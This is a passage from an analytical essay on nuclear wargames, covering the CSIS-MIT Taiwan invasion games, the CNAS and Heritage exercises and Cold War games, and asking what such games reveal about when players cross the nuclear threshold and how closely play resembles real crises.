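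Reddie and Goldblum also cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who in 2022 found little quantitative evidence of gaps between elites and the public. This supports using ordinary people in experiments that compare conditions. If a cyber weapon or a smaller bomb changes both groups' behaviour in the same way, researchers can learn about the change from either group. But the groups could still start from different rates of nuclear use. For example, a treatment could double nuclear use from 2 to 4 per cent among officials and from 20 to 40 per cent among students.

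A game with teams can produce a lower rate of nuclear use than a survey of individuals, even if experts and the public have identical views. Suppose 30 per cent of people favour a nuclear strike, close to the overall figure in the 2024 surveys. A randomly chosen team of five has about a 16 per cent chance of choosing a strike by majority vote, and a 0.2 per cent chance if the decision must be unanimous. The effect depends on the initial level of support. When 60 per cent of individuals favour a strike, as in Sagan and Valentino's survey, a majority vote raises the chance to 68 per cent.

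Having to live with the consequences doesn't seem to be enough to make players show restraint. SIGNAL players faced retaliation and still used nuclear weapons in most games. But they acted alone, and Reddie and Goldblum ask whether teams would have played differently.

The scenario probably explains more of the gap between the surveys and the Cold War games than expertise or format does. Pauly's players held back mostly because they feared retaliation or saw no military use for nuclear weapons. The Iran surveys largely removed both reasons, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and respondents read in the article that the strike would end the war. If the American players in the DETEX games had been as sure as the survey respondents that a nuclear strike would work, some might have launched one too.

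No published comparison separates these explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving the Iran scenario to both officials and members of the public, with some people in each group answering alone and others in teams. Adding a version in which Iran could retaliate would test the scenario's effect. Reddie lists the difference between elite and ordinary players as an open question in the field.

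## Games in which players used nuclear weapons

National security experts sometimes use nuclear weapons in games. In 2024, CSIS and MIT ran 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and players launched nuclear attacks in eight of them. Three of the eight ended in a general nuclear exchange, in which both sides launched large-scale attacks on each other's homelands. Only two of the 26 games in Pauly's Cold War records involved nuclear use. Most of the Taiwan games put one side's commanders in a losing war and then let them recommend a nuclear strike, which may explain the difference. Expertise probably doesn't explain it, because the Taiwan games also drew on officials, officers and scholars, many of them senior.

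### Fifteen invasions of Taiwan

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) describes every game in the series, which Mark Cancian ran with Matthew Cancian of the US Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of MIT. They adapted a map game they had built for a conventional war over Taiwan, setting it in 2028 and adding nuclear weapons. Eighty-five experts took part, and only one of them played more than once. About a third were senior figures, such as generals, admirals and former high officials.

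Separate teams played China, the United States and Japan, and the US team also moved Taiwan's forces. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, and probability tables determined the results of attacks. After every turn, the teams could exchange notes and offer a ceasefire on one of four terms: Chinese troops on Taiwan would surrender, withdraw in stages or keep an enclave, or the United States would withdraw. The organisers varied which targets on the Chinese mainland the US team could strike with conventional weapons, and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

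The game summaries give the following sequence for the eight games with nuclear attacks, counting days from the invasion:

| Game | First nuclear attack | First reply | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 12: China hit the Taiwanese leadership bunker | US continued the conventional war | General nuclear exchange |
| 4 | Day 14: China hit Taiwanese ground forces | US nuclear attack on Chinese nuclear forces | General nuclear exchange |
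| 5 | Day 31: China hit Taiwanese ground forces | US nuclear attack on Chinese troops in Taiwan | Return to the pre-war situation |
| 6 | Day 8: US hit Chinese nuclear forces | Chinese nuclear attacks on US nuclear forces and Taiwanese troops | Chinese enclave |
| 9 | Day 36: China hit Taiwanese ground forces | US continued the conventional war | Chinese enclave |
| 10 | Day 21: China hit US warships | US conventional strikes on early-warning systems | General nuclear exchange |
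| 11 | Day 15: China hit air bases in Japan and military targets in Taiwan | US nuclear attack on Chinese nuclear forces | Chinese enclave |
| 13 | Day 15: China hit Taiwanese ground forces | US accepted a ceasefire | Chinese enclave |

China launched the first nuclear attack in seven games and the United States in one. In two other games, 12 and 14, China detonated a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which disrupts electronics without destroying anything on the ground. It also carried out a nuclear test in Game 14. If any nuclear detonation counts as use, the total rises from eight games to ten.

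Players seem to have regarded the high-altitude bursts as less than a nuclear attack. In Game 12, the China team did not fit more warheads to its missiles, to signal that it would not escalate, but later set off a burst over the Pacific that made a squadron of American bombers turn back. The US team replied with conventional missiles, and China eventually agreed to withdraw.

### From a failing invasion to a nuclear strike

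Most of the games began well for China. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, including two aircraft carriers. But submarines, bombers and missile launchers on Taiwan were attacking China's landing ships. As the fleet shrank, it could not deliver enough supplies to the troops ashore. Between the third and fifth weeks, Chinese units usually became too weak to attack, and the team playing China had to choose between a poor settlement, likely defeat and nuclear weapons.

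In Game 5, the China team chose nuclear weapons on day 31 and fired three high-yield warheads at Taiwanese ground forces. China had no low-yield weapons in that version of the game, and the explosions also destroyed five of its own battalions. Across the games, Chinese strikes on ground troops destroyed an average of 18 Taiwanese battalions, about 15 per cent of the total. Estimated civilian deaths ranged from 80,000 to 350,000.

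Even players who used nuclear weapons tried to avoid retaliation through their choice of target. China teams generally thought that an attack on bases in Japan would bring the same response as an attack on the United States. Ports and airfields were usually in or near cities. Moving ships were hard to hit with nuclear missiles, and China could sink them with conventional ones anyway. Taiwanese troops seemed the least risky target to attack that would still make a military difference.

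The US team in Game 5 retaliated with tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese troops on Taiwan. According to the game summary, it used ten, but *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Matthew Cancian, 2025) gives the number as eight. The attack destroyed almost the whole invasion force. The China team nearly fired again, but agreed to return to the pre-war situation after the US team promised not to recognise Taiwan as independent.

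Game 2 used the same version of the scenario and ended far worse. On day 12, China used one nuclear weapon against the leadership bunker in Taipei, killing an estimated 80,000 people. The US team kept fighting conventionally. Nine days later, China threatened to use nuclear weapons against Japan unless it left the war. The US team responded with a nuclear attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo, and both sides then destroyed each other's cities.

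Nuclear attacks on cities led to general nuclear exchanges in three games and to a US surrender in Game 6. In that game, the US team refused China's terms, then accepted them after China attacked Honolulu with a nuclear weapon. Game 6 is therefore an exception to the conclusion of Mark Cancian and his co-authors that nuclear attacks on cities always provoked further attacks of the same kind. In Game 10, China struck American cities first, after the US team let a 24-hour ultimatum pass, although the report's overview suggests that every general exchange began with an American attack on a city. The games are good reason to fear attacks on cities, but four cases are too few to establish what such attacks usually lead to.

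### What the eight games count

Players used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 games (53 per cent), but Mark Cancian and his co-authors warn that this is not the probability of nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. They designed the games to study the military reasons for using nuclear weapons, and kept political reasons against it to a minimum.

Players acted as regional military commanders, with full control of their conventional forces. They could recommend a nuclear attack, but only national leaders, played by the control team, could authorise one. The organisers told players that those leaders would deal with the political and moral questions. They also told players to reach their objectives "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons", and warned that failure would have national and personal consequences.

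The control team approved every request for nuclear use because the organisers wanted to observe as many cases as possible. Players did not know this, and some may have recommended a strike more readily because they expected a political leader to review it. Mark Cancian and his co-authors think that real political leaders would be more likely to restrain their commanders than to push them towards nuclear use.

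The combat rules also increased the number of games with nuclear use. Under these rules, China tended to succeed early and then lose, and China teams faced a failing invasion in 12 of the 15 games. With different assumptions about ships and missiles, China might have won more often and had less reason to use nuclear weapons. The series is therefore much better evidence of what commanders recommend when losing than of how often a war would put them in that position.

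The rate of nuclear use was much lower per decision than per game. In the 14 games for which the summaries give a date, the time up to the first nuclear attack or the settlement totals 297 days, or about 85 turns. Each game had two nuclear-armed teams, so players had about 170 opportunities to use nuclear weapons first. They did so eight times, or just under 5 per cent of the time. By comparison, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, where each team made a single plan. In these 14 games, however, nuclear use rose steeply when the invasion failed. Seven of the 12 China teams in that position used nuclear weapons.

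Players showed considerable reluctance to use nuclear weapons even in this unfavourable setting. The other five China teams with failing invasions accepted a phased withdrawal, although two of them had set off high-altitude bursts. Many players told the organisers that they were committed to not using nuclear weapons, despite instructions to judge nuclear use by its military value. Some feared escalation, some wanted to preserve the nuclear taboo, and some American players did not want their country to be the first to use the weapons since 1945.

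Players were also reluctant to use nuclear weapons after the other side had done so. When China used nuclear weapons first, the US team immediately replied with its own in only three of seven games. In the other four, it kept fighting conventionally or gave in, but two of those games still became general nuclear exchanges later.

### Why losing teams fired

These games are the strongest evidence from wargames for the theory that leaders facing defeat take desperate gambles. China teams that saw defeat as a threat to Communist Party rule were tempted to risk using nuclear weapons. Some China specialists among the players thought China's leaders would do the same. Others believed the party could survive a failed invasion and try again later.

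The results allow a rough calculation of whether the gamble made sense. By the formula for a losing leader, the chance of success must exceed (*N* − *D*)/(*N* − *T*), with *D* for defeat, *T* for a stalemate and *N* for a failed strike. Three of the seven Chinese first strikes ended with an enclave on Taiwan, which was the best result China obtained in the series. Suppose the chance of success was therefore 3/7, and set *T* at 0 and *N* at 100:

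(100 − *D*)/100 < 3/7, so *D* > 57

A strike would make sense only if defeat were more than 57 per cent as bad as the average failed strike. Three of the four failures killed hundreds of millions of people, so no leader who cared mainly about the population could reasonably accept those odds, but a leader who expected to lose power and perhaps be killed might. The organisers' warning about personal consequences may have encouraged players to reason this way, because it made defeat worse for the commander as well as for the country. The players did not know the odds in advance, and seven cases give only a very rough estimate of them.

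The theory of pre-emption fit the games less well. American attacks sank Chinese submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and destroyed nuclear warheads during strikes on conventional rockets. In Game 2, the US team deliberately used conventional weapons to attack every Chinese nuclear force it could reach. No China team seriously considered a nuclear response to these attacks, because the teams believed that enough of their missiles would survive to retaliate. By the *F/S* test, striking first would have saved them very little, though heavier losses might have changed their minds.

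Contrary to expectations, Chinese nuclear use also appeared no less likely when the rules restricted US conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland, though the number of games was small. China attacked first with nuclear weapons in two of the six games with the loosest rules for such strikes, three of the four with intermediate rules, and two of the five in which the US team could not strike the mainland at all.

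Low-yield weapons also made little difference. China teams used nuclear weapons first in four of the seven games in which they had low-yield weapons and in five of the eight in which they did not, if high-altitude bursts are counted. Adding smaller weapons did not clearly increase nuclear use in SIGNAL either, though it did in the survey. One China team without low-yield weapons said that having them might have made it consider nuclear use earlier, so they may have an effect too small to detect in 15 games.

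In Game 6, the US team gambled on a nuclear attack because it misjudged how the war was going. It was shocked by its losses and thought it was being defeated, but the referees considered the losses normal and expected the United States to recover. On day 8, the team attacked China's nuclear forces with more than a thousand warheads, which would probably have killed at least ten million people immediately. It hoped China would surrender because retaliating could lead to the destruction of China's cities. China retaliated anyway, killed several million Americans and obtained its enclave. The US team in Game 7 was just as discouraged, but offered China an enclave without using nuclear weapons.

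Neither American team believed that defeat would threaten the US system of government, although both had reason to fear the collapse of American alliances. A nuclear gamble can therefore be attractive even when a leader's survival is not at stake. Matthew Cancian writes that both the designers and the players were surprised that the games could escalate to a global nuclear war.

### Two CNAS studies

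The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, found less pressure to use nuclear weapons in two tabletop exercises in summer 2022. CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023) describes them as a controlled comparison of two Chinese arsenals. China had about 700 warheads in the first, set in 2027, and more than 1,000 in the second, set in 2030. At the start of the war, both China teams threatened nuclear use to keep the United States out, but neither saw much advantage in using nuclear weapons early because their conventional forces were strong enough to fight the war.

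In one of the CNAS games, a team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland. Mark Cancian and his co-authors identify this as the 2030 exercise. We can't tell whether the larger arsenal in that version caused the attack, because CNAS ran each version only once and changed the assumed date as well as the arsenal. The decision may have come from the particular players or from how the fighting went.

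The China teams considered limited strikes because they doubted that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons. The American players found it hard to believe that China would abandon its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. CNAS, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, described them as "stuck in a Cold War mindset" because they expected their larger arsenal to deter even limited attacks. Counting on an opponent's reluctance may lead a side to take more risks. If the American players saw a nuclear response as implausible, for example, they had less reason to avoid striking the Chinese mainland.

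The attack on Guam is also hard to reconcile with the CSIS-MIT games, in which mainland strikes never led a China team to seriously consider nuclear use and nobody attacked Guam. The CSIS-MIT finding rests on more games, but it cannot show that such strikes are safe, because the CNAS exercise produced a clear counterexample with players from the same professional community.

*Over the Brink* (2024), a later CNAS study, describes two exercises about a war over Taiwan that had already lasted more than a month. China was slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. At the end of the first move, the organisers had China launch a nuclear strike on several American military targets, whatever the players had done. The teams then played freely for two or three turns.

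The players chose only the response. They disagreed sharply about whether the United States should retaliate, and CNAS warns that such disagreements could lead a real government to compromise or give in. It also concludes that the two sides might exchange tactical nuclear attacks without starting a general nuclear war. Mark Cancian and his co-authors complain that CNAS gives few details about each exercise, which makes the players' responses hard to compare with the three immediate nuclear replies in seven CSIS-MIT games.

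Organisers can guarantee that a wargame includes nuclear war by scripting it. If they leave the decision to the players, they may spend days preparing a nuclear exercise in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon. Mark Cancian and his co-authors accepted that risk because players who make the decision themselves know how the war reached that point and feel more responsible for what they decide. Their study can therefore provide some evidence about both the decision to use nuclear weapons and its consequences.

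### The Heritage exercise

*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes Azure Dragon, a Heritage Foundation game with 15 experts. Keay and Peters designed the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation, but let the players decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. The scenario began three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030. China had 20,000 troops on the island and had withdrawn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States was short of precision munitions and fuel, and its forces were one step below their highest level of alert.

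Despite these conditions, neither team used nuclear weapons in the first three of the four turns. The US team moved nuclear-capable aircraft to South Korea, Japan and Australia as a warning. China threatened to strike Guam and tested a missile. In the third turn, American submarines and aircraft disabled China's navy, but Chinese troops defeated the US and allied forces on the island. The US team was still discussing how to respect Chinese red lines, and its conclusions included "Don't nuke the beachhead".

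The US team had nearly run out of munitions and jet fuel by the last turn. In that turn, it ordered bombers to attack Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with both nuclear and conventional weapons. The China team had never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first, because it was winning and believed its position would improve with time.

China was usually losing in the CSIS-MIT games and was usually the first to use nuclear weapons, while in Azure Dragon the United States was losing and used them. A single game proves little, but together the games suggest that nuclear use depends more on a team's position in the war than on which country it represents.

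Keay and Peters, however, distinguish the attack from a desperate gamble because the American government was not in danger of falling and the purpose was to destroy Chinese air power. But the strikes on ground troops in the CSIS-MIT games also had a military purpose, and the US team in Game 6 did not fear for its system of government. The distinction depends on reserving the word "gamble" for leaders whose own survival is at stake. In the survey after Azure Dragon, every participant agreed that imminent conventional defeat could justify using tactical nuclear weapons first.

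The shortage of munitions is a bigger difference. US teams in the CSIS-MIT games ran out of their best anti-ship missiles within days, but none used nuclear weapons to replace them, because they still had other ways to sink ships. The American players in Azure Dragon were running out of both fuel and munitions. A shortage may lead to nuclear use only when it leaves a team with no useful conventional option.

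The exercise does not support Keay and Peters's claim that escalation could stay below a large-scale exchange. The American attack came in the final turn, so the China team could not respond. Its members said afterwards that they had agreed throughout the game to retaliate against any nuclear attack, and would have considered nuclear explosions over air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters write that a large-scale exchange would have followed if play had continued.

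Both organisations also cite their games in a dispute over whether the United States has enough tactical nuclear options. Keay and Peters argue that it has too few, and the Heritage Foundation had already proposed adding more. Matthew Cancian draws the opposite conclusion from the CSIS-MIT games, in which no US team thought it lacked a suitable nuclear weapon. These policy conclusions deserve more caution than the record of which teams used nuclear weapons and when. The Heritage Foundation has also based simulations with an AI model on Azure Dragon.

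### Two exercises from 1983

Governments have run much larger exercises involving nuclear war, but it is often hard to tell who decided what. In Able Archer 83, held in November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, political leaders in the scenario approved a limited nuclear attack. When this failed to stop the enemy, commanders requested further nuclear strikes and carried them out on the last morning of the exercise. Able Archer was a rehearsal, like the Warsaw Pact exercises of the 1960s, so these strikes cannot count as a free decision to use nuclear weapons.

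Proud Prophet, a game held at the US National Defense University in June 1983, seems closer to free play. The Hoover Institution lists participants from the State Department, the CIA and many of the major military commands, along with an officer nominated by each service chief. The organisers also included questions that interested Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who attended as a chronicler, says that limited nuclear strikes in the game led to a general nuclear exchange.

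The official record is of limited help in checking that account. The Pentagon has declassified its report on the game but removed much of the text, according to War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. Public accounts rely mainly on Bracken's book, an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and a *New York Times* article by William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber know far more about the game than outsiders do, but neither is an independent source. Without the missing text, it is hard to know how much the control team shaped the escalation.

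Proud Prophet is still evidence that a game can end in nuclear catastrophe without inexperienced players or a think tank's simplified rules. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024), a blog post that discusses the 1983 game and the CSIS-MIT series together, notes that the more recent games were narrower and left out ethics and wider politics. Proud Prophet and the CSIS-MIT series differ so much in design that combining their results would not produce a meaningful rate of nuclear use.

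### When players cross the nuclear threshold

The best-documented games, those by CSIS-MIT, CNAS and Heritage, differ in who was losing and in whether the players chose to begin the nuclear war:

| Games | Side that fired first | Its position in the war | Who chose the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven CSIS-MIT games | China | Invasion failing | Players |
| One CSIS-MIT game | United States | Wrongly believed it was losing | Players |
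| One CNAS exercise from 2022 | China | US had attacked the mainland | Players |
| Both exercises in *Over the Brink* | China | Slightly ahead in one, slightly behind in the other | Organisers |
| Azure Dragon | United States | Losing and short of munitions | Players |

Players chose to begin a nuclear war in ten of these games, not counting the high-altitude bursts. In nine, the team that fired believed it was losing. The CSIS-MIT series allows a comparison with teams that did not believe they were losing. At least 14 of its 30 nuclear-armed teams believed they faced defeat, 12 playing China and two playing the United States. Eight of them attacked first with nuclear weapons, and none of the other teams did.

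The organisers did not randomly assign teams to lose, and teams that planned badly might also have been more willing to take risks. But fixed combat rules caused much of the Chinese failure, so differences between players are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The early high-altitude bursts are the main exception. Two China teams used them on the first day, before the invasion could have gone wrong, apparently because the bursts offered a military advantage without killing anyone directly.

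In all these games, a large war had begun before anyone used nuclear weapons. War alone is not enough, since none of the 47 teams without a cyber weapon in the International Crisis Wargame used nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. Those teams never received a report that their army was collapsing, whereas the players in the CSIS-MIT games watched their ships sink and their supplies run out over several weeks.

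A military role may also make nuclear use more likely, though it doesn't seem to be necessary. The CSIS-MIT players were commanders, while those in Azure Dragon acted as committees advising their national leaders. In both games, someone else formally made the final decision, whereas the cabinets in the International Crisis Wargame had no superior to approve or refuse their plans. Responsibility for the final decision could therefore explain some of the cabinets' greater restraint, but the scenarios differ too much to measure its effect.

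Researchers could test this by rerunning the CSIS-MIT game with other experts playing the president or Chinese leader. In half the games, these players would decide on the commanders' requests, and in the other half the control team would approve every request as before. The share of requests that the leaders refused would show how much of the nuclear use in the original series depended on automatic approval.

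## How closely play resembles decisions in a real crisis

Players in a wargame may be more or less reluctant to use nuclear weapons than real leaders, depending on how the game differs from a crisis and which way each difference pushes the players. Objecting that it was only a game doesn't show which is true, because the objection applies both to games in which players showed restraint and to games in which they used nuclear weapons.

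| How a game differs from a crisis | Likely effect on nuclear use in the game |
|---|---|
| Nobody dies, and the players go home afterwards | More |
| Players want something to happen, and perhaps to win | More |
| The two sides have few ways to talk to each other | More |
| Allies and officials cannot obstruct a decision | More |
| Colleagues' opinions are almost all a player can lose | Probably less |
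| The control team may forbid nuclear moves | Less |
| Play stops at a fixed time | Either: fewer occasions to fire, but no retaliation after the last move |
| Fear and exhaustion are mild | Either |
| Advisers and academics play presidents | Either |
| Compatriots play the enemy | Either, depending on how aggressive they imagine the enemy to be |

### Why players may be bolder than leaders

Players can order a nuclear attack without having to live with the results. Schelling wrote in 1987 that games have a "playful quality" and let people try policies they would not yet want to answer for (quoted in the blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020). Barringer and Whaley suspected that the lack of real penalties might encourage risk-taking, and their survey of MIT players gives this some support. Of the 77 players who answered, 25 said they had been more willing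 to take risks than they would have expected, 9 said less willing, and 43 noticed no difference. If players were equally likely to lean either way, a split as uneven as 25 to 9 would occur about one time in a hundred. But the effect was probably modest, since more than half noticed no difference.

Games may also encourage players to act when a government would wait. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) argues that games give players "a strong bias toward action". League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, know the method well but offer no measurements. The MIT survey contains a hint of this bias. Of 76 players, 27 said that one team generally won a game, while only ten saw world politics as a contest in which one side's gain is usually the other's loss. The two questions are not equivalent, but some players evidently found the games more competitive than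 real politics.

Averch and Lavin give the best account of how a game's design can speed up escalation. Their teams could exchange only formal notes and hotline messages, which Control screened. They couldn't send an ambassador for a private talk or use an unofficial agent whose words the government could later disown. As a result, waiting or sending a diplomatic note without a military move tended to look weak. Teams therefore paired firm notes with military moves, which the other side took as a sign of willingness to escalate.

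Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly than a game, though they were unsure whether it would stop at a lower level. They proposed letting opposing players confer directly while Control listened. Real governments do not always communicate well either. President Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that the two governments had been "so far out of contact".

Carrying out a decision is also easier in a game. Averch and Lavin point out that officials sometimes resist or divert even a president's orders. Allies can be a bigger obstacle. In *Politically Unthinkable*, the nuclear strategy scholar Jeffrey Michaels quotes William Kaufmann, an American strategist who took part in allied discussions about Berlin. Kaufmann recalled that the allies would not touch the nuclear option "with a 40-foot pole". He said that when they joined Schelling's Berlin games, nobody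 on their side was ever willing to do anything. In RAND's games, Control played the allies, so the American team never had to persuade people who feared for their own cities.

### Why players may be more cautious than leaders

One MIT player described working in front of peers under "strong competitive and professional pressure to perform well". An official who ordered a reckless nuclear strike in a game could damage their reputation, while being too cautious would probably do it little harm. A group that admired boldness might instead encourage players to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders have advisers watching them too, but they also risk the destruction of their country, so their colleagues' opinions should matter less to them.

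Organisers sometimes take nuclear decisions away from the players. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, a short text by a US Air Force missile wing, reports that many current exercises either have a control team that prevents a nuclear exchange or effectively end once nuclear hostilities begin. It gives no figures, but the wing has direct experience of nuclear exercises.

If Control forbids nuclear moves, researchers can't infer anything about players' reluctance from the absence of nuclear use. If Control only stops play after the first nuclear attack, researchers can still count how often players use nuclear weapons first, but they can't observe the retaliation. Players who know that a nuclear attack will end the game may also hold back because they want to keep playing. Anyone counting games without nuclear use therefore needs to know what Control would have allowed. In the Taiwan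 games by CSIS and MIT, Control approved every nuclear request, which probably made nuclear use more likely.

Control also pushed towards escalation in Schelling's Berlin games, with little success, so its interference cannot explain the players' restraint there. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who played in one of the games, recalled that Schelling kept feeding in new information, but "we damped it down". Schelling said the most impressive thing about them was how hard it was to keep the crisis going. Both men were speaking about 25 years later, but their accounts agree even though Schelling had been trying to prolong the crisis and Kaysen to end it.

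RAND's later games on European crises escalated readily, even though the central one also concerned Berlin. Schelling's scenarios began with unrest in Eastern Europe, in which neither superpower had to be the aggressor. In two of the three RAND games, the Soviet side was trying to change borders or the status of Berlin by force, and the American players felt they could not accept the result. The scenario seems to have mattered more than the artificiality common to all these games.

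### Fear, fatigue and the president's role

Fear could make a real leader more or less likely to use nuclear weapons. By the *F/S* test, a leader who becomes more afraid of an enemy strike has more reason to strike first. But in the International Crisis Wargame, teams whose command system was vulnerable mostly became more cautious. Those players were in no real danger, and nobody knows whether a leader who was truly frightened and had slept badly for a week would also become more cautious.

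Players work under time pressure, but it comes from the organisers' timetable. In the first of RAND's three crisis games, teams had about an hour to agree on a plan, and Averch and Lavin concluded that this was too short for members to settle their differences. Games with fixed sessions are a poor match for real crises, in which a cabinet might have days to decide, as Kennedy's did over Cuba, or only minutes if radar showed incoming missiles.

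The people who play presidents may be more willing to use nuclear weapons than presidents are. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1969 that think-tank analysts could treat tens of millions of deaths as acceptable, while a political leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of the country's cities as a catastrophic blunder. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that nuclear use occasionally appeared on lists of options for Vietnam. Three administrations still fought the war with conventional weapons, and the United States eventually lost. Both men had served in the governments they described and had an interest in making them look prudent, but the outcome in Vietnam supports their accounts.

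A president can decide alone to use nuclear weapons, while most games require a team to agree. Having to persuade a committee may reduce nuclear use in a game, although casting an adviser as president may exaggerate it.

The Red teams, who play the enemy, also distort the games. Averch and Lavin knew of no historical crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as far as their Red teams did. Red usually answered each American step with a similar one. In the Cuban missile crisis, that would have meant the Soviet Union putting pressure on Berlin, which it did not do. They attributed Red's behaviour partly to its players being unable to reproduce Soviet values and interests. An enemy who always matches the last move makes a crisis more dangerous, so American players in these games may have faced a harder test than their government did.

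Nobody has measured most of these effects separately, so researchers cannot use them to correct the results. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent of games. If the lack of real consequences doubled that rate, leaders in the same situations would use them 4 per cent of the time. If the presence of colleagues halved it instead, the real rate would be 16 per cent. If both happened, the effects would cancel out and the real rate would be 8 per cent.

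### How absorbed the players were

A game with bored players would be poor evidence of how people behave in a crisis. When Barringer and Whaley asked MIT players how involved they had been, 50 of 77 (64.9 per cent) answered "extreme" or "intense", 23 said moderate, and four said low. Of the 25 players interviewed in person, 19 had good or fair recall of the crisis they had played, in some cases as long as six years later.

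These figures may overstate how involved the players were. Only 82 of the 148 players answered the survey, and those who enjoyed playing may have been more likely to reply. MIT was also evaluating its own method, and Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games, acknowledged this risk in the preface. But it is unlikely that most players were bored. Even if all 66 players who did not respond had been uninvolved, 50 of the 148 would still have found the experience extreme or intense.

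However, people can be intensely absorbed in a game that isn't realistic, such as chess. The survey also asked what had been particularly realistic about the games. Of the 62 players who answered, 20 mentioned how live strategies interacted, and 18 mentioned how decisions were made. Although most players were deeply involved in the games, only six named emotional involvement in the crisis or identification with the country they were playing.

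John McNaughton's remark about the realism of Schelling's games, which Ludvik found persuasive, fits this pattern. McNaughton made it during the Cuban missile crisis, so he could not have been praising the games for predicting how the crisis would end. He may have recognised the arguments among advisers, or the difficulty of guessing what Moscow wanted.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that involvement made players in the two RAND games of the 1950s more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. If this is right and holds more generally, even an absorbing game should understate the restraint of real leaders, who are more involved still. The MIT survey could have provided a first test, because the same people answered questions about involvement and aggression. Comparing their answers could have shown whether the most involved players were also the least aggressive, but the published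 results list the answers to each question separately.

### Levine, Schelling and Jones on what games can teach

RAND staff argued about the value of crisis games while still running them. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones set out their views in drafts that circulated through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine later published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant. All three had first-hand experience of the method. Jones had designed the procedures of the games that Averch and Lavin describe, and Levine had taken part in them.

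Levine objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenario departs from actual events, and the players differ from the leaders they represent, so a game may be a poor source even of hypotheses. Levine also worried that playing one plausible scenario would make it seem more probable than the many that nobody had played. Readers might then take the outcome as a confirmed conclusion about policy, even if it had no value as evidence.

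Jones defended the scenarios, arguing that a designer could start from that day's newspapers, add only the next few years' military equipment, and get a plausible crisis. He correctly expected the Arab-Israeli conflict to continue until at least 1970, and was also right that the dispute over Cyprus would probably last as well. His argument answers part of Levine's objection, since a scenario need not be fanciful. But Jones did not claim that such games could predict what would happen. He considered them better than some alternatives, such as preparing to fight the last war again.

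Schelling defended games on different grounds. He required a game to have at least two sides making decisions separately, neither of which knew everything the other was planning. This produces misunderstanding, bluff and intimidation, which no analyst can produce alone. Schelling compared the analyst's difficulty to that of someone who hides a face in a picture and has to show it to another person to learn how hard the face is to find. In his 1987 essay he added that nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

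Schelling's definition excludes many tabletop exercises and the International Crisis Wargame, whose teams had no opponent. These exercises can still provide evidence of reluctance, but they leave out misunderstanding between opponents, one of the main ways a real crisis could overcome that reluctance.

Schelling's argument seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than the one people often make about nuclear restraint. If a game reveals a route to nuclear war that planners had overlooked, they can study it without assuming that the players behaved exactly like a president. They would need that assumption to claim that leaders would hold back 90 per cent of the time. Levine's objection to "ersatz people" therefore weakens such predictions much more than it weakens the use of games to find overlooked routes to war.

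Levine's worry about probability is easier to check. Barringer and Whaley's survey asked former players 14 questions about crises from the MIT games, so the answers of those who had played each crisis can be compared with everyone else's. Only one question showed a clear difference. All eight people who had played the Angolan civil war expected it to set off a chain reaction across Africa, as it had in their game, compared with 34 of 62 others. A gap that large would appear by chance on at least one of 14 questions about a quarter of the time. Playing through an outcome did not generally seem to make people expect it, although a moderate effect could go undetected in groups this small. The survey could not test how policymakers who had only read a report would react.

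### Why nuclear use is common in scenarios

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the scenarios behind war plans and weapons programmes often include nuclear use. Michaels attributes the difference to the purpose of these scenarios. Scenario writers want to work out what to do after a government has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they assume that decision, which has been the hardest part of real crises.

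Michaels gives three reasons for this. Leaders fear that others will retaliate with nuclear weapons or follow their example. They also fear other consequences, such as sanctions and the loss of allies. The third reason, which he considers the most neglected, is that nuclear weapons are seldom an appropriate way to achieve a political aim. Players in the Cold War games often doubted that the weapons would help militarily. Michaels makes the broader point that a weapon can destroy its target and still not achieve what the government went to war for.

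He proposes that a credible scenario should meet four conditions. It should:

- show why nuclear weapons would serve a political aim better than the alternatives;
- describe circumstances extreme enough to reverse a long-standing policy of non-use;
- identify who has the authority to decide, and when they do so;
- show that those people understand how nuclear use would change international politics.

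Michaels applies the test to the main American scenario of the 1970s, in which the Soviet Union destroys America's land-based missiles and then threatens its cities. Critics at the time mostly asked whether the attack would work. Hardly anyone explained what Soviet leaders wanted badly enough to take the risk, beyond vague aims such as getting the United States out of Europe.

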